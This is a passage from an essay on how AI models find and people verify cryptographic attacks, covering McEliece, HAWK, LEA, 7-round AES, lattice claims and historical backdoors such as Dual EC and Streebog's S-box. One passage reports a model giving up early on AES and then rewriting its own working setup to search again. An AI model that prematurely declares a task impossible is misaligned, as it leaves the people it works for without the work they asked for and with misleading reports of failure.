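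Nobody knows the right starting figure for a given scheme, but past contests give some guidance. Bernstein (2025) reported in *The McEliece cryptosystem* that attackers had by then broken 48% of the 69 submissions accepted into the first round of NIST's post-quantum contest, including 25% of the 48 that came through that round intact. The rate was higher, at 36%, for the schemes that NIST picked for the second round, perhaps because they drew more attention. A starting figure of 20% is therefore not excessive for a young public-key scheme, though it would be far too high for AES.

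### When long survival misleads

The years a scheme has lasted are good evidence of its security only if the right people were looking for attacks in the right place. SIDH, the key exchange at the core of the post-quantum candidate SIKE, was published in 2011 and lasted eleven years. It used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and its security was supposed to rest on the difficulty of finding a secret isogeny between two public curves. So that both sides could arrive at the same key, each side also published where its secret map sent certain points on the first curve. In 2022, after SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's contest, cryptographers used those points to recover the map. According to AI Frontiers, the attack took about an hour on an ordinary PC.

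The attack used a theorem from 1997, which was older than the scheme. Much of the earlier scrutiny had therefore come from people who didn't know the relevant mathematics, so their years of failed attacks were weaker evidence of security than they seemed. The attack also needs the published points, so it doesn't solve the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. Here too, the scheme was broken without disproving the assumption that the underlying problem is hard.

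The McEliece scheme, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, has lasted much longer. Its modern version, Classic McEliece, has a reputation as the cautious choice. The public key is a large table of bits that describes an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes. The sender encodes a message and deliberately flips some bits of the result. The owner of the private key can repair them because the code secretly belongs to a structured family called binary Goppa codes. To everyone else it should look like a random code, and nobody knows a fast way to repair errors in a random code.

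In *The syzygy distinguisher*, Randriam splits the security of McEliece into two assumptions. The first is that repairing errors in a random code is hard, a well-studied problem that specialists believe is hard even for quantum computers. The second is that the public key looks random, which is a more ad hoc assumption specific to schemes of this type. Most of the reassurance from McEliece's long record applies to the first assumption.

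In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues published *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, which describes a *distinguisher*, a method of telling a McEliece public key from a random table. The method sets one column aside and finds polynomials that equal zero at all the others. If the columns come from a Goppa code, those polynomials must also equal zero at the missing column, much as a curve fitted to most of the points on a hidden circle will pass through the rest. In a random table, they often don't. The running time grows as *n*^O(log *n*) for a code of length *n*, far more slowly than the exponential growth that designers hope for, and the method applies to every Classic McEliece size that NIST considered. Ghoshal and colleagues call their estimates of the computation required improved but not yet practical. They also describe a decryption method that relies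 on unproved assumptions. They found the attack by accident, after failing to build a method for fetching a database record without revealing which one.

Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, estimates that the distinguisher needs 2^114 to 2^124 operations, depending on the key size, and 13 to 380 exabytes of memory. The best general method of correcting the errors needs 2^151 to 2^287 operations, but it recovers a message, while the distinguisher only recognises a pattern. The Classic McEliece team had never promised that its keys look random, so the result doesn't disprove any of the team's stated claims. Ivezic also reports that people found the main result without AI, and that OpenAI's Codex then checked it, drafted some of the proofs and worked on the resource estimates.

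Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* called this distinguisher important in light of the record of such attacks. Within two weeks, Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, proposed a way to use it to recover the private key. In *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, Apon (2026) objected that the method treated certain equations as independent when experiments showed that they were not. Vedenev replied that his October revision avoids the problem. In that revision he estimates that the attack takes 2^90 to 2^101 bit operations, not counting memory access. He also used the attack to solve two small, previously unsolved public challenges.

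*Bit Operation Cost of “Holdout” Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) gives higher estimates, from about 2^127 to 2^145, but they still put all five standard sizes below their claimed security levels. The estimates also leave out memory traffic and depend on assumptions that nobody has tested at full size.

Nobody has recovered a key of the size used in real systems, and the heuristic assumptions may turn out to be wrong. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, had recommended Classic McEliece since 2020, but by late October, according to Fernandez, it was advising against new deployments. The scheme's 48-year record was good evidence that errors in random codes are hard to correct, but it revealed little about whether the hidden structure was secure. The BSI's change of advice is reasonable even if no practical break ever follows, because that record no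 longer justifies the confidence people had in it.

### Publishing the failures

A laboratory could supply better evidence than the passage of time, since it knows which schemes its models attacked and for how long. Outsiders usually hear only about the successes. If a laboratory says nothing about a scheme, its model may have attacked it for a month without success, or for only an afternoon, or may never have tried. The estimate of *d* should be very different in each case, but outsiders can't tell which case applies.

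On 20 November 2026 Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer at the University of Michigan, asked AI laboratories to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. The Block reports that he also asked them to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes his warning that the current uncertainty "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could drive people away from sound ones. When Anthropic published its lattice papers ten days later, it did report that its tests had found no way to make the new attack practical. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* concluded that laboratories will need to share what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took.

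Some failed searches for attacks are already public. Naskrecki listed three targets on which his agents found no attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggested that the more significant result of Anthropic's work on AES may be that Mythos found nothing stronger than a modest improvement against 7 rounds. That is a fair point, but readers can't quantify how much such a failure supports a cipher's security without knowing how often the same model, given the same time, finds attacks that do exist.

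Laboratories could measure this by planting weaknesses in schemes, or by using schemes whose attacks the model has never seen, and counting how many the model finds. A shared set of test problems would make the figures comparable. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark intended partly for stress-testing candidate schemes before deployment. Access for outsiders would also matter, because others must take a laboratory's report of its own failures on trust until someone else can repeat the search.

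If a model finds 90% of planted weaknesses, that shows it can find the kinds people know how to plant, but not that it can find unknown kinds. Nobody could have planted the weakness in SIKE before 2022, for example, because nobody knew about it.

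## Checking attacks that machines find

When a model reports an attack, people first have to find out whether the attack is real. Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that even if models are good at producing real results, they are much better at producing misleading results that look real. Working code quickly shows that an attack is real, but some attacks exist only as arguments.

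### Attacks that run

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST advanced in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its public key describes a disguised version of a simple lattice, and its private key is the transformation that disguised it. An attacker has to find a hidden transformation between the two lattices, a task called the lattice isomorphism problem.

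Claude Mythos Preview's attack uses a symmetry. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, and mathematicians call any such movement of a lattice onto itself an *automorphism*. Every lattice has a trivial one that sends each point to the opposite side of the centre. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had studied how an attacker could use a less obvious one. According to Anthropic, their work proved that an efficient way to find such an automorphism would permit an attack, but left open whether one could feasibly be found in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, and knowing how the disguised lattice maps onto itself reveals something about the disguise, which leaves an attacker fewer possibilities to search.

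Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible. Another kept working on it, and after exchanging messages, the two eventually agreed that it worked. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

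HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. The expected number of operations needed to recover one of its keys fell from 2^64 to 2^38, or about 275 billion. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes proposed for real use, it fell from about 2^150 to 2^108. Anthropic describes this as halving the effective key size. Both exponents fell by less than half, but the designers would still need much larger keys to restore the security they had claimed.

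The attack on HAWK-256 takes a few hours, so anyone who doubts it can test it on a new key pair without trusting Mythos or Anthropic and without understanding automorphisms.

No one can run the attack on HAWK-512. It would take 2^108 operations, or about ten million years on a million machines that each perform a trillion operations a second. That estimate comes from a mathematical argument about how the number of operations grows with size, and the run on HAWK-256 confirms it at only one small size. People therefore had to follow part of the work themselves, which they could do because the attack combines tools that specialists already knew. Green wrote that it invents no fundamentally new mathematics and that someone had simply applied the known tools more thoroughly.

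*From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers reviewed the results and withdrew the scheme in July. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake. Recovering HAWK's keys still took far too much computation to be practical, and doubling their size would have restored the lost security. But larger keys would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the main argument for it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, took the episode as a sign that NIST's evaluation process was working. That is partly fair, although experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry.

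Mythos also attacked LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that appears in an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 units of work, so no one could have run it. The new attack needs fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) encrypted plaintexts, and Anthropic says it finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers check the attack by choosing a random key, running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key.

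Anthropic's researchers are confident that the attack works but don't yet fully understand it. When they described the result, they still had to determine exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover than others, and how it extends to 14 rounds. Their test was enough to show that 13-round LEA is weak, but it doesn't show whether the full cipher, which has 11 more rounds, is. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, the AES finalist with the "high" security margin. Published attacks on 6 rounds had needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts.

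Factoring is even easier to check. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and spare graphics processors to break a weaker RSA key in ten days. Thoughtworks names neither the key nor its size, so readers can't verify the break from the report alone. Publishing the factors would let others check it. For example, RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. Anyone given two factors of it can multiply them on a home computer in far less than a second and compare the product with the published number.

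Runnable attacks are also the easiest kind to use for measuring models. Anthropic and researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, which packages many ciphers so that outsiders can have models attack them and compare successive models. A program can grade an attack that recovers a key. But if a model argues at length that an attack would be 300 times faster than the last one, someone has to read the argument to grade it. A benchmark that relies on automatic grading therefore measures a model's skill at running attacks better than it measures whether the model's arguments on paper are right.

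### An attack on paper: seven rounds of AES

Mythos's attack on AES applies to 7 of the 10 rounds used with 128-bit keys, and nobody will ever run it at full size. It is a *meet-in-the-middle* attack, the same type that makes Triple DES weaker than its key length suggests.

Double encryption is the simplest example. Suppose someone encrypts a message with DES under one 56-bit key, then encrypts the result under another. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 attempts. An attacker who knows the message and its final encryption can instead encrypt the message under all 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. She then decrypts the final ciphertext under each possible second key and looks up the result in the table. The correct pair of keys produces the same value from both directions. She uses a second known message and its encryption to rule out accidental matches. The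 attack takes about 2^57 operations and a table of 2^56 entries.

AES doesn't split into two such convenient halves. Attackers guess parts of the key, calculate what the data in the middle rounds would have to look like, and search for that pattern in a table prepared in advance. In the best earlier attack, one stage had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look each one up. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the pattern that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256. It named this fingerprint the Möbius Bridge. Similarly, someone solving an anagram can sort the letters alphabetically and look up the result in a list of words whose letters have been sorted the same way, instead of trying every order.

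The fingerprint takes longer to calculate than the value it replaces, so Mythos had to save time elsewhere. The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures the running time. According to Green, it takes 2^89 operations, which would put the earlier attack at about 2^97 to 2^99.

The attacker must also persuade someone to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under the secret key. A million machines, each encrypting a trillion blocks a second, would need about 20 years for 2^89 encryptions but about 1.3 million years for 2^105. The new attack speeds up the attacker's own calculations but doesn't reduce the number of messages needed.

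Because nobody can run the whole attack, a checker has to verify the claim in parts. She has to confirm that the fingerprint is the same for all 256 values, which she can prove with algebra and test on random examples. She also has to check that wrong guesses rarely match an entry in the table, because a fingerprint that discards too much information would hide the correct key among false matches. Then she has to count the operations in every stage, including those needed to calculate fingerprints, and express them all in the same unit. An error in the count could erase much of a 200-fold gain without any single step looking wrong. Green thinks the attack is real progress but questions how much of the improvement would remain once someone had worked out every detail.

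The model found the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that the human work took several hundred hours, including learning enough of the field to judge the claim and preparing the paper. The researchers were not cryptographers, and a specialist in meet-in-the-middle attacks would presumably have worked faster. Still, two outsiders followed this attack, which counts against the prediction that people will be unable to follow machine work in depth. They took several times as long to check the attack as the model took to find it, which supports the prediction about pace.

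The same project showed why a laboratory's failed searches are hard to interpret. Mythos's first runs on AES found nothing, and the model wrote that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to believe the task is impossible and don't try. The model then rewrote its own working setup to look for new ideas. Over the following days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, mainly telling it not to settle for easy targets. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it would have recorded a failed attack on AES. Outsiders might have counted that as evidence of AES's strength, even though the model could have found an attack on the 7-round version and the first runs had not seriously searched for one.

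### Results about keys of enormous size

One result in Anthropic's four lattice papers of 30 November 2026 is harder to check and easier to misread. The most prominent paper describes a quantum algorithm for some versions of the mathematical problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on for their security. Its claim is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes how the computation an attack needs grows as keys get larger. Such a claim can be true and important to theorists without making any key in current use easier to break.

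The best public account of the cost is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks before publication. Leaving out smaller factors, they give the running time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*),

where *n* is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, *k* is the number of polynomials in the secret, and poly(*k*) is some fixed power of *k* or a sum of such powers. In ML-KEM, *n* is always 256, while *k* is 2, 3 or 4, depending on the chosen size. If *k* stays fixed and *n* increases, the cost grows as *n*^O(log *n*), the same slower-than-exponential growth as that of the McEliece distinguisher.

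A rough example shows how an attack can be useless even though its running time grows slowly. Suppose the older attacks take 2^(*n*/2) operations and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ *n*)²), with *k* fixed. Choosing 16 favors the attacker, for reasons given below.

| Coefficients in each polynomial | Older attack, in operations | New attack, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
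| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3136 |

In this example, the new attack overtakes the old one at about 4,800 coefficients, when both need more than 2^2000 operations. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardised schemes use polynomials with 256, 512 or 1,024 coefficients. Designers strengthen ML-KEM by adding more polynomials rather than increasing *n*, and the extra polynomials greatly increase the number of operations the new attack needs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), therefore expects the effect on real encryption to depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce this extra work.

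News reports gave conflicting figures for the quantum computer that an attacker would need. NPR reported at least 2^1000 quantum bits, or *qubits*, the units that hold the machine's data, and noted that this would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. Thoughtworks wrote of "billions" of reliable qubits. CIRG's own figure is 2^1000 quantum *operations*, and the group says that even this is far fewer than an attack on the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would need. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) also gives its figure in operations, as a number with at least 302 digits, which is the length of 2^1000 written out.

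NPR therefore seems to have mistaken a number of operations for a number of qubits. Neither figure for the machine's size is well supported, because CIRG's assessment includes no estimate of qubits and Thoughtworks does not explain how it arrived at billions. The number of operations alone rules out the attack. A machine with a billion qubits, each performing a trillion operations a second, would need about 10^280 seconds for 2^1000 operations, or some 10^262 times the age of the universe. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy.

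CIRG's members used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, so the independent check relied partly on machines. This matters less in judging whether the attack threatens ML-KEM, because the attack would be hopeless even if the estimate were 2^500 times too high. A claim that an attack needs 2^120 operations instead of 2^128 would leave no such room for error.

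The theorem itself is harder to verify. Ryan said, according to Free Press Journal, that findings like this are hard to check because the machines they are meant for don't exist. Programmers can simulate a quantum algorithm on an ordinary computer, but only for very small cases, which reveal little about how the algorithm scales to very large ones. Experts have to read the argument or rely on the Lean proofs that came with the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns, however, that formal correctness doesn't establish every claim as published. Ryan expected the experts to need weeks or months.

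The outside reviewers took the result seriously but did not treat it as an emergency. CIRG concluded that, at the sizes in use, the new attack requires vastly more computation than the older ones, which are already impractical. But it thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and said the key question was whether they would make real systems easier to break. Anthropic's position was similar. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as calling the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices might prove weak in future.

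The other three papers, by contrast, support the case for *unstructured* lattices, which don't use the polynomials and need larger keys. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and refine estimates of how effective known techniques are. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes of either type. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for unstructured schemes.

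CIRG distinguishes the new algorithm from some other recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any method must take to solve certain logic problems. To check the attacks in full, a person must also check the refutation. If machines build on one another's results in this way, people will have to read more and more before accepting the latest one.

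### Claims that failed

Wrong claims about lattices can look much like Anthropic's until an expert reads them. Three such claims in three years would each have been far more damaging than Anthropic's if true, because each described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm.

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors when the random errors are small enough relative to the modulus. Known reductions mean the algorithm would also have solved approximate versions of basic problems in every lattice, including unstructured ones. Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) cautioned that nobody had yet peer-reviewed the paper, and passed on a reader's comment that earlier claims of this kind had turned out to be wrong or to work only in special cases.

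Six days after Chen's paper appeared, a user of the Lean proof assistant asked in *Quantum algorithms for LWE* (Robson, 2024) whether anyone was trying to verify the paper's main components. Another user suggested waiting until people had read it. Readers had already pointed out an impossible choice of parameters, and Chen had posted a correction. Two days after the question, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of the algorithm, and Chen said that he didn't know how to fix it. The claim no longer held, but Chen left the paper up for its other ideas.

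In May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University posted *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)*. It claimed a polynomial-time quantum attack on module learning with errors, for the same type of polynomials that ML-KEM uses. Apon, who later disputed the McEliece key-recovery attack, objected that the method relies on a quantity that is the same for every secret that goes with a given public table, so calculating it reveals nothing about which secret the owner chose. Thomas Espitau pointed out that the algorithm produces a single polynomial, but a solution to the problem is a short list of several. He also said that the section on HAWK cited one of his papers for a result that the paper does not contain. Either of the first two objections is enough to invalidate the argument, and the preprint gives no reason to doubt ML-KEM.

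Daniel Simon's claim built on stronger earlier work. His August paper, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), started from a result by Regev, who had shown how to solve a closely related problem with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers some other hard question. Regev's oracle solves subset-sum problems, which ask which numbers in a list add up to a given total. His method uses it to erase leftover information that would otherwise spoil the quantum calculation. Simon claimed that he could erase this information without the oracle.

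That step was also where critics found the problem. fprox notes in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that Simon had called the manuscript a preliminary draft, and links to a refutation written in Lean. fprox later added "No!" to the title.

Experts refuted Chen's and Simon's claims in days, while Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to check a modest improvement on 7-round AES. This is partly because one false step refutes a proof, but confirming it requires checking every step, so quick refutations are a poor guide to how long confirmation takes. A week in which nobody finds an error is weak evidence that a proof is right, since Kempe's flawed proof stood for eleven years. Claims that threaten the web's encryption also attract the best specialists at once, whereas a machine-made paper that improves an attack on a minor cipher by a factor of ten would probably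 attract none.

Luo's claim and Anthropic's concerned almost the same problem. Specialists could tell which to believe by looking at what the algorithms did with the secret, but a non-specialist could not have told from the abstracts.

### What a check costs

| Claim | Time to find it | How people can check it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of an RSA key | 10 days | Multiply them | Under a second |
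| Attack on HAWK-256 | About 60 hours | Run the code on a new key | A few hours |
| Attack on 13-round LEA | Not published | Run it on a random key | About an hour, or a few |
| Attack on 7-round AES | About a week | Rework the argument and the count of operations | Nearly a month for two people |
| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | Not published | Read the proof, then estimate the cost at real sizes | Two weeks to a first assessment |

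The third premise of the main argument is wrong for attacks that can be run. People don't have to understand such an attack to know that it recovers keys, and checking it takes far less work than finding it. Better models won't change this. If a future system found an attack on ML-KEM that no person could understand, anyone with some computer time could still confirm it by running it on a new key pair.

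The AES attack, by contrast, took the machine one week to produce and two people nearly a month to check, or about eight weeks of work for one person. If laboratories produced one such claim a week, checking them would occupy eight people full time. A branch with 300 specialists could check at most about 37 a week, even if every specialist gave up research and teaching. Producing 37 claims a week at $100,000 each would cost around $190 million a year, which a large AI company could afford. This calculation is crude, because experts would work faster than Anthropic's researchers did, and the $100,000 is for one success and may not include failed attempts. But false claims would also need checking, and Green expects many of them. Anthropic says that checking Claude's results had already taken up the vast majority of its cryptography researchers' time for months.

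This is the strongest support so far for the second premise, but it concerns only pace. In the cases outsiders can examine, people who took the time were able to follow what the machine had done.

People who claim an attack can do some of the checking work. HAWK's designers made their scheme easy to check by publishing HAWK-256, a version small enough for a real attack to break, and two of the small McEliece challenges served the same purpose for Vedenev. If every candidate came with a range of such targets, reviewers could check claims with working code first. They would have to make exceptions for attacks that can't be tested this way. The attack on 7-round AES has no small version that would prove the full count of operations, and no one can run the lattice algorithm at any size that matters. Claims like these will still need a specialist's time or a proof that a machine can check.

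## Designs that hide a weakness from their reviewers

The people who attacked HAWK and SIKE could assume that the designers had tried to make those schemes secure. A *backdoor* is a weakness that someone adds on purpose so that they can use it and others cannot easily find it. An honest mistake may be just as serious, but the designer doesn't know about it. Designers also make choices that they never explain, which may weaken a scheme, strengthen it or make no difference.

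All three can look the same in a specification. Reviewers can ask the designer to justify the design, but a dishonest designer will have prepared an answer. They can also try every attack they know, but this won't protect them from a designer who knows another one. An AI system that knew far more mathematics than any cryptographer would put all human reviewers at this disadvantage, which the reviewers of DES also faced in the 1970s.

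### Secret rules that made DES stronger

DES scrambles data with eight tables called *S-boxes*, each of which replaces six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so an attacker could break it with simple algebra if the tables were linear too. The US government published the tables but not the rules that IBM had used to fill them. IBM had taken technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, and many people suspected a backdoor.

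One of the designers published the rules twenty years later. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that by 1974 the IBM team knew of an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way, and follows the difference between them through the cipher. DES combines the data with the key by an operation written ⊕, which flips a bit of the data wherever the key has a 1. Because the same key flips the same bits in both messages, *a* and *b*, the difference between them stays the same:

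(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key *k* has cancelled out. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In the first table, for instance, an input difference of 110100 produces the output difference 0010 in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. If enough likely changes follow one another through the rounds, the attacker can recognise the pattern in the encrypted messages and start to work out the key.

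IBM's rules made long chains of this kind improbable. No output difference could occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and other rules forced a difference to spread to more tables in neighbouring rounds. The most likely chain gets through two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. An attacker needs it to hold six times in succession to cover twelve rounds, which has a probability of about 1 in 2^47. The best differential attack on DES needs about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible to collect.

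Differential cryptanalysis became public around 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir write that Coppersmith told them shortly before the book went to press that IBM had known the technique all along. The IBM team had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because anyone who read the design rules could have worked out the attack, and it was effective against many other ciphers.

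In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues, who were outsiders, recovered several of the rules by working backwards from the tables. They could tell that IBM had arranged the tables deliberately. But although they could follow every step of the cipher, which is the most demanding grade of checking, they couldn't tell whether the arrangement helped the users or the NSA.

Coppersmith acknowledges that he has an interest in defending his own design, but anyone can now compare the tables with his rules. The IBM designers knew about one attack some sixteen years before the public did, but they had not fully prepared for the next. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed *linear cryptanalysis*, which uses simple equations relating messages, encryptions and key that hold more often than chance would allow. One of IBM's rules gave partial protection against it. Coppersmith describes a stronger version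 of that rule that would have helped more, but as far as he remembers, the team didn't use it.

### Two points on a curve

The clearest case of a probable backdoor in a public standard is Dual EC DRBG, or Dual EC. It generates random numbers, which computers need to make keys. Such a generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream, and anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. The NSA provided the design. NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four approved generators and listed only its own staff as authors.

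Dual EC uses an *elliptic curve*, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives *sP*. This is quick to calculate, but nobody knows a quick way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step, it calculates *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It then calculates *sP*, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next *s*.

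Now suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output they reconstruct the point *sQ*, and then they multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Multiplying an output by *d* gives the attacker the next secret number, from which they can calculate everything the generator will produce afterwards. The same calculation works with ordinary numbers. If *Q* is 5 and *P* is 15, then *d* is 3. A secret number of 7 gives an output of 35, and three times 35 is 105, which is 7 × 15. Here *d* is easy to find, but on the curve nobody can find it by looking at the two points. Somebody who made one point from the other would know it. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

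Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this weakness in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had replaced *Q* with a point for which they knew the secret number *d*, and in every trial 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. A suitable *d* always exists on a curve of this kind, but they said they couldn't know whether the designer had it, and they didn't accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought their warning to a wider audience that November. NIST replied in a letter that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard.

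NIST's staff had heard of the problem well before 2007. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that a public procedure could have produced it instead, but the NSA had rejected this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Two researchers at Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Ferguson reported it to the American standards committee that year. NIST then added instructions for generating one's own points, but a product that used such points could not pass government certification.

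The reviewers failed because they deferred to the designer, not because they lacked the mathematics. The backdoor takes one line of algebra, and several people had found it before the standard came out. In an internal draft, Kelsey noted that he had reached the limit of his competence on Dual EC and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check the text.

In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken cryptographic standards. NIST immediately advised against using the Dual EC generator. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its software library. NIST (2014) dropped the generator from the draft of a revised standard in April, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version, about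 eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows *d*. Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, had to substitute their own points to test real libraries. They then recovered the internal state of one version of RSA Security's library in about two and a half seconds, and of another in about an hour. OpenSSL's certified version failed its own self-test whenever anyone switched Dual EC on, so the certifiers had apparently not tried it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. His account doesn't explain why products with different points couldn't be certified, or why Johnson had to keep quiet. The evidence that somebody planned the backdoor is circumstantial but strong.

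Attackers can also take over an existing backdoor. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that unknown attackers had altered the operating system of its NetScreen devices. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016), one alteration replaced *Q*, which let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic that customers believed to be private.

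### A table that its designers called random

Streebog, a hash function, and Kuznyechik, a symmetric cipher, are Russian national standards from 2012 and 2015. They share an S-box named π, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The designers published the table without explaining their choice. When cryptographers asked about it at conferences, the designers answered in effect that they had picked it at random from some set of tables and had lost the program they used.

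In *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1 (Full Version)* (2016), Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko showed that the S-box π has a hidden structure. Two of them later found a second way to build the table. Perrin then found a third, much simpler way, which he described in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* and which consists of three short equations. Anyone can check the equations by running a script of a few dozen lines, which prints the same 256 entries as the Russian standard.

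There are about 2^1684 ways to rearrange 256 bytes, and only about 2^83 of them have this structure. Perrin's *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020) therefore puts the chance that a random table would have it at about 2^-1601. That chance is too small for the match to be explained by analysts trying many patterns until one fit. Even if they had tried 2^1000 families of tables, each as small as this one, the chance that a random table would belong to any of them would still be below 2^-600.

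The structure might matter for security. It divides the 255 nonzero bytes into 17 groups of 15, and π moves 16 of those groups as whole blocks. Arnaud Bannier proved in his doctoral thesis that a certain type of backdoored cipher needs a table that keeps groups together in a similar way. π meets only half of his condition, because its output groups have the required form but its input groups don't. Perrin and Bonnetain (2019), in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, add that the designers also concealed the structure of Streebog's mixing step, and that the two parts interact in ways that nobody fully understands yet.

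Perrin has found no attack that uses this structure. In October 2019 he met the reported designer of the table, who still maintained that it was random. DES also had undisclosed structure that proved benign, so the pattern doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. But IBM only withheld its reasons, while the Russian designers gave an account that is either false or so incomplete that it misleads. Perrin advises avoiding both standards until the designers explain them, and he thinks users don't need to settle what the designers intended. That seems right for anyone who can choose a cipher, since AES does the same job as Kuznyechik and the AES designers explained their table.

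### Constants from a public rule

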